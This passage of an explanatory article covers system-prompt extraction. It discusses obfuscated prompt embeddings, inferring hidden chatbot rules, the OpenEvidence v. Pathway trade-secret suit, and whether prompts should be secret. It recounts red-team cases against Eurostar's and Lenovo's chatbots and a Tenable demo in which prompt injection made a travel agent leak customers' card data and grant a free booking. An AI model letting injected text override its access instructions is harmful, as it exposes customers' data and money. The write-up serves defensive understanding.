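Pape and colleagues also gave the attacker a copy of the model and the stolen embeddings. Converting each embedding to the nearest real token produced mostly nonsense. A more elaborate search for readable text with the same effect as the embeddings recovered fragments such as "pirate accent" but no coherent prompt. An ordinary user has neither the model nor the embeddings, so this attack mainly matters if someone breaks into the company's servers.

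### ProxyPrompt and system vectors

Two related methods also replace the prompt's text with numbers. ProxyPrompt searches for replacement embeddings too, but it looks for ones that keep the chatbot working and produce a poor substitute for the original prompt if an attacker gets the model to put them into words.

System vectors are lists of numbers that the builder trains and the software adds to the model's internal activity partway through its calculations. They replace the system prompt, so the context window contains no system prompt for the model to repeat. The model may still be able to describe how it behaves, since the vectors must influence its replies to be useful.

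Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, can have a similar effect. Pape and colleagues compared their embeddings with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing because it trains only a small add-on to the model. The two reproduced the original behaviour about equally well, but the add-on needed roughly 328 times as much storage as the embeddings.

None of this suits data that changes from one conversation to the next. Running an optimisation for every order record would be impractical, and the assistant has to state the delivery date in plain words.

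### What a builder can use

The numerical methods all require access to the model's internals, both to find the numbers and to feed them in. Commercial services normally accept only text. A company running an open model on its own servers can use these methods, but it has to repeat the search when it edits its instructions. It will generally have to do the same when it upgrades the model, because embeddings found for one model generally won't work on another. This also makes the embeddings less useful to a thief.

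| Measure | Custom GPT | Commercial model behind the company's own software | Open model on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove keys and private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch off unneeded tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check access before the model gets a record | Only in a connected outside service | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated embeddings, ProxyPrompt or system vectors | No | Only if the provider supports it | Yes |

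The builder of a custom GPT has the fewest options, because anything in a knowledge file is available to every user. A record that only some users may see has to stay in an outside service that identifies the user itself before answering. Most other companies lack access to the model's internals, but the measures that protect passwords and personal records all work with commercial models.

### What users can still work out

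Even a perfectly hidden system prompt affects the chatbot's behaviour, which users can see. OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can work out many of a chatbot's restrictions just by using it. Ordinary questions like those Jiang and colleagues tested also reveal its role and limits, and a builder can't block them without making the chatbot useless to honest customers.

Numerical rules are especially easy to infer. Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses transfers above a secret limit, a whole number of dollars from 1 to 10,000. A customer who tries the middle of the remaining range each time will find the exact figure in at most 14 attempts, because 2^14 (16,384) is more than 10,000. Moving the limit into the payment software stops the customer from exceeding it, but each acceptance or refusal still reveals as much. Similarly, a customer who mentions a lower price to the garden shop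 and gets 15 percent off has learned most of the discount rule, wherever the shop keeps it.

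## What harm do leaks cause, and should instructions be secret at all?

A customer who works out the garden shop's discount rule costs the shop 15 percent of a sale. Some leaks cost far more, but many do no harm because the leaked text contains only a description of the chatbot's job and some advice about tone.

### Four kinds of harm

Builders often worry most that someone will copy their product. A custom GPT without files or outside connections consists of little besides its instructions, so anyone who extracts them can set up a working copy in minutes. The garden shop is at less risk, since a rival with its system prompt would still lack its stock, order system and customers. Li and colleagues mostly failed when they tried to copy agents, which suggests that complicated products are also harder to copy.

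Exposed data mostly hurts people who had no part in building the chatbot, such as the customers in a shop's order records. This harm is also the hardest to undo, because customers can't easily change their address or Social Security number, whereas a builder can rewrite a leaked prompt the same afternoon.

A leak can also help with further attacks. A system prompt may show which tools the chatbot can use and which requests the builder expected. Li and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the prompt may make prompt injection easier.

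The last harm is embarrassment, which was the main result of the Bing Chat leak in 2023. The damage depends on what the company told the chatbot. Few people would care that the garden shop wants its assistant to sound cheerful, but they might be very angry if it had told the assistant to keep quiet about a dangerous fault in its hedge trimmers.

### Eurostar, Lenovo and an invented travel agency

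In 2025, the security company Pen Test Partners examined the train operator Eurostar's customer service chatbot. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the researchers bypassed the guardrails and extracted internal information about the system. They could also insert HTML, the code used to build web pages, into the chatbot's replies. An attacker could use this flaw to display a misleading link, for example.

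The flaws don't seem to have harmed any customers. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts or internal platforms. Pen Test Partners worried that the same flaws would become more serious if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings or personal details.

Eurostar fixed the flaws but handled the report badly. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that Pen Test Partners first wrote to the company on June 11 and got no answer. The researchers finally reached its head of security through LinkedIn on July 7. Eurostar had apparently outsourced its handling of such reports at about that time, and had no record of the warning. At one point it accused the researchers of blackmail, even though it had a public programme for reporting flaws.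 The accusation probably drew more attention to the story than anything the chatbot revealed.

mldangelo, a developer of a tool for testing the security of AI systems, argued that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities at all. The exception was the HTML flaw, which Eurostar needed to fix. The chatbot also failed to verify certain ID numbers, but the researchers had not shown that this affected other users. As for the extracted information, mldangelo's view was that builders shouldn't treat prompts as secrets in the first place. Pen Test Partners had itself written that the issues "weren't desperately serious".

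That assessment seems fair for the chatbot as it was then. But a company that takes a month to notice a warning about a harmless chatbot may take just as long to notice one about a chatbot that can change bookings.

A flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot, could have done more damage. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes how researchers combined prompt injection with an ordinary website flaw in the chatbot. An attacker could have used the combination to steal session cookies, which keep a person logged in to a website, and to run malicious code. The entry describes access to Lenovo's corporate systems only as a possibility. Lenovo has fixed the flaw.

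Lena's system prompt hardly mattered here, because the danger came from what the website did with the chatbot's output. Hiding the prompt perfectly would not have removed that danger.

The third case was a test on a chatbot that no business was using. The security company Tenable built an AI travel agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which lets employees create AI agents without writing code and connect them to company systems. The agent could make and change bookings without human help. SecurityBrief UK reports that Tenable loaded it with demonstration customer records that included names, contact details and credit card information. The agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking.

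Tenable found that a simple prompt injection could override those instructions. The agent disclosed several customers' records, including credit card information, and let the researchers book a free holiday. This was a demonstration, so no real customers were harmed. A real travel company with the same design could have lost money and exposed its customers' data in a single conversation.

Tenable's agent had the weakness described in the previous section, because the identity check was only an instruction to the model. More broadly, Tenable is concerned that tools like Copilot Studio let any employee build such an agent, including people who have never had to think about access checks.

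Researchers looking for weaknesses produced all three cases, so the cases show what can go wrong but are poor evidence of how often criminals succeed.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

The best-known legal dispute over prompt extraction concerns a copied product. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical research. On February 26, 2025, it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in US federal court.

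According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie registered in September 2024 with the identification number of a real medical professional in Florida. In November, he allegedly made dozens of attempts to get the system prompt, many disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence demanded in December that Pathway stop, and said that Pathway later tried to use the service again.

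Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in June, gives a much milder account. It describes one 15-minute chat by Mullie, a licensed Canadian doctor who used his real name and email address. It says he entered an inaccurate number because Canadian doctors don't have one. It adds that OpenEvidence's technical lead had posed as a doctor to try Pathway's product, and that companies in the industry often test each other's chatbots.

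The main claims rested on two federal laws and a contract. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access.

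| Claim | OpenEvidence's argument | Pathway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway took, or threatened to take, a system prompt that gave OpenEvidence its competitive edge | OpenEvidence never specified the secret, and Pathway obtained nothing |
| Computer access | Mullie got in with a stolen identification number | The website was public, and the chat did no damage to OpenEvidence's systems |
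| Breach of contract | The terms of use banned impersonation and prompt injection | The site did not make unregistered users accept the terms, and OpenEvidence suffered no harm |

OpenEvidence also sued for unfair competition and under a copyright law that forbids people to get round technical protections.

OpenEvidence's biggest difficulty was showing that Pathway had the prompt. The complaint lists some of what Mullie typed but leaves out the chatbot's answers. Pathway says these all stated, in varying words, that the question was outside the chatbot's scope. OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt, a phrase lawyers use for things a client believes but can't yet prove. OpenEvidence suspected Pathway had other accounts under false names, but it had not identified the conversations from those accounts.

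Any success the chatbot had in resisting extraction helped OpenEvidence argue that it had protected its prompt, but made it harder to argue that anyone had taken it. A court can also forbid a threatened theft of a trade secret, which may be why the complaint so often accuses Pathway of threatening to acquire the prompt as well as acquiring it.

Pathway also complained that OpenEvidence had not shown its prompt to the court, even under seal, and had instead described it with metaphors such as "blueprint" and "crown jewel". The objection is reasonable, because a system prompt may mix a valuable method with instructions that any medical chatbot would need, such as to cite its sources. A court can't protect the method without knowing which part of the prompt contains it.

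Pathway's argument about computer access was weaker. It relied on *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 decision by an appeals court in the western United States, to argue that the computer-access law doesn't apply to public websites, but that decision doesn't bind a court in Massachusetts. The chatbot was also only partly public. Anyone could ask OpenEvidence two questions a week, but registered healthcare professionals had no such limit and got a more powerful model. Mullie had a registered account. Pathway's argument about damage was stronger, because courts have often read this law as covering technical harm such as corrupted files, while OpenEvidence mainly claimed the cost of investigating and blocking accounts.

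No court decided between them. Doximity, a larger company that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October, keeping the right to sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, about a week later.

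The Doximity dispute lasted another year and grew to include lawsuits from both sides. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported on October 20 that the two companies had settled. As a result, none of the three suits will end in a verdict on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Will AI Upend IP?*, a review of Massachusetts trade-secret cases, had already called the Pathway suit perhaps the most closely watched of them and noted that it left the important questions unanswered.

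### Is a prompt protected if users can get it by asking?

American law lets people take apart an honestly obtained product to learn how it works. Jennifer Kenedy and Jorden Rutledge, two trade-secret lawyers writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025), point out that a company may dismantle a rival's machine but may not break in and steal the blueprints. They think it is unclear whether prompt extraction is more like the dismantling or the theft.

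OpenEvidence compared testing a rival's chatbot to buying a rival's soda and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. The comparison fits Mullie's alleged use of someone else's identification number. It fits the questions put to the chatbot less well, because OpenEvidence had given the chatbot its secret instructions and relied on it not to reveal them to users.

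James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks the questions amount to reverse engineering. He told Bloomberg Law, in *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), that people compete to be the first to get a new model's system prompt. Fabio Marino, a lawyer, said in the same article that someone with legitimate access who simply asked the right questions could argue that they had taken nothing improperly. On this view, the false credentials were the most useful part of OpenEvidence's case, and a competitor who had registered honestly might have been much harder to sue.

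A ban in the terms of use may not change that. Law Bulletin Media cites a 2012 decision in which a federal court in California held that breaking such terms does not make reverse engineering an improper way to learn a secret. The owner could still sue for breach of contract, but would generally gain less than from a successful trade-secret claim. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that a company can't create a trade secret by forbidding reverse engineering and then releasing an AI system from which the public can easily get the information.

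But a secret doesn't need perfect protection. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law about a 1970 case in which an appeals court found that photographing a half-built factory from an aeroplane could be improper. The owner did not have to roof over the site to keep its rights. Goldman expects a court will eventually decide that some chatbot maker did enough, even though a clever person got past its defences. He also noted that what counts as easy to find out can change, since aerial photographs were expensive in 1970 but are now available to anyone with Google Earth.

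OpenEvidence said it encrypted its code, made employees sign confidentiality agreements, and let only a few of them see the system prompt. These measures guard against theft and leaks by staff. The company relied on its terms of use, training the model to resist prompt injection, and banning accounts it caught to stop users from extracting the prompt through the chatbot.

Whether that is enough should depend on how hard the prompt was to get. A builder who left a custom GPT undefended in 2023, when researchers used simple requests to extract nearly every system prompt they tried for, would struggle to argue that the prompt was well protected. A company has a much stronger argument if it uses one of the models that resisted Serpa and colleagues' attacks in 2026, tests it before launch and watches its logs. Many models fall between these cases and will describe their instructions the first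 time somebody asks.

OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover hidden context could be awkward for such a company in court. But the advice is about what builders can safely rely on, while the legal test is whether the owner made a reasonable effort to protect the information. Taking goods from a display case is still theft even if the shopkeeper assumed that thieves could open it.

Kenedy and Rutledge write in Law Bulletin Media that judges normally assess a company's precautions by looking at how the secret got out, but a chatbot's owner may be unable to explain why the model revealed its prompt on one occasion and refused on another.

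### Reasons to keep instructions secret

A good system prompt can take a lot of work. OpenEvidence describes its own as the product of years of investment and experimentation. It argues that companies will have less reason to do such work if anyone can take the result. This is the usual argument for protecting trade secrets, and it applies most strongly to small builders whose whole product is a set of instructions.

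The value of most prompts is hard to know. Grimmelmann called OpenEvidence's claims about the damage exaggerated and, in Bloomberg Law, described system prompts as "a really thin layer of instructions" on top of an existing model. His description fits the garden shop's assistant well. It may be less fair to a long prompt full of medical examples that specialists have tested one by one, but OpenEvidence never published its prompt, so outsiders can't tell which kind it had.

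The other good reason for secrecy is that some rules, such as the garden shop's discount rule, stop working once people know them. If students know that a tutoring chatbot gives the solution after three failed attempts, some will fail three times on purpose. Someone who knows which signs of fraud a bank's chatbot checks for can avoid them.

A builder can test whether a rule depends on secrecy by imagining that every user has read it. The shop's instructions to be polite, to answer in the customer's language and to consult the repair manual would work just as well, but the discount rule would not. Keeping that rule secret still helps the shop, because most customers won't think to mention a lower price, but secrecy mostly slows the rule's spread rather than preventing it.

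### Reasons to publish them

Users have an interest in knowing how a chatbot has been told to treat them. Suppose the garden shop instructs its assistant to recommend the shears with the highest profit margin whenever a customer asks which pair is best. The customer thinks they are getting advice, and nothing in the answer reveals that it is a sales pitch. A human salesperson might do the same, but most people expect it from a salesperson, and one assistant can give the same slanted advice to thousands of customers a day.

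The interest is even stronger when a chatbot discusses politics or health. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and said it would publish Grok's prompts from then on so that the public could review them. A few lines of hidden text had changed what a very large number of people were reading. Users noticed only because the replies were so strange, and a subtler change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

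The extraction studies have repeatedly shown that secrecy is also weak protection, and relying on it can make a builder careless. A company that thinks nobody will read its system prompt has less reason to keep passwords and unfair instructions out of it. Planning to publish the prompt would probably make the company read it through first. City AM similarly wrote that the Eurostar flaws showed how easily a chatbot could create a false sense of security.

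Publishing a prompt gives attackers the exact wording of the builder's rules, which should help them somewhat if Li and colleagues' results hold more generally. But a determined attacker can often extract the prompt anyway, so the extra risk comes mainly from people who wouldn't have bothered to extract it. Those people could do little harm with a chatbot like Eurostar's, which has no access to customer accounts. A chatbot that can issue refunds needs checks in ordinary code whether or not its prompt is public.

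### What companies publish and what they let models withhold

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. Pathway Medical used this as evidence that a system prompt is not automatically a trade secret. That is true, but the example doesn't show that every builder can publish its prompts without hurting its business. Anthropic's main product is the model, which nobody can reproduce from the prompt, whereas a builder who rents that model may have little to sell besides its prompt.

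These published prompts also leave out most custom chatbots. Anthropic and xAI publish the instructions for their own apps, but not those that other businesses write for chatbots built on Claude or Grok. Readers also cannot be sure that a published prompt is the one currently in use. They can compare it with what the chatbot reveals, as Zhang and colleagues did with Claude 3 Sonnet, so prompt extraction can serve as a public check on the company.

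OpenAI and Anthropic both compromise on the secrecy of businesses' instructions in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model may decline to reveal confidential instructions but should not lie about them or deny having a system prompt. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, likewise lets Claude keep a system prompt confidential without actively deceiving anyone about it. Whatever the business has instructed, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't give the reason, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

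The garden shop's assistant could therefore refuse to discuss its discounts, but it should not tell a customer that the shop has none. This protects customers from being lied to, though the shop loses some secrecy because a refusal strongly hints that discounts exist. It does much less about the biased advice on shears, because a customer who never thinks to ask about the assistant's instructions won't be told about the bias or get a refusal that hints at it.

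A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats system prompts as something a buyer may want to see. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. A supplier can disclose the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents to show that it has been open about any political judgments built into its model. The rule applies to government purchases and does not require suppliers to publish anything.

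Disclosing prompts to a buyer or a regulator could settle part of the dispute over secrecy. An inspector could read the garden shop's prompt, object to the instruction about profitable shears and leave the discount rule confidential. Customers would have to trust the inspector to read the prompt, and the shop would have to send in a new copy every time it changed it, which some chatbot operators do every few days.
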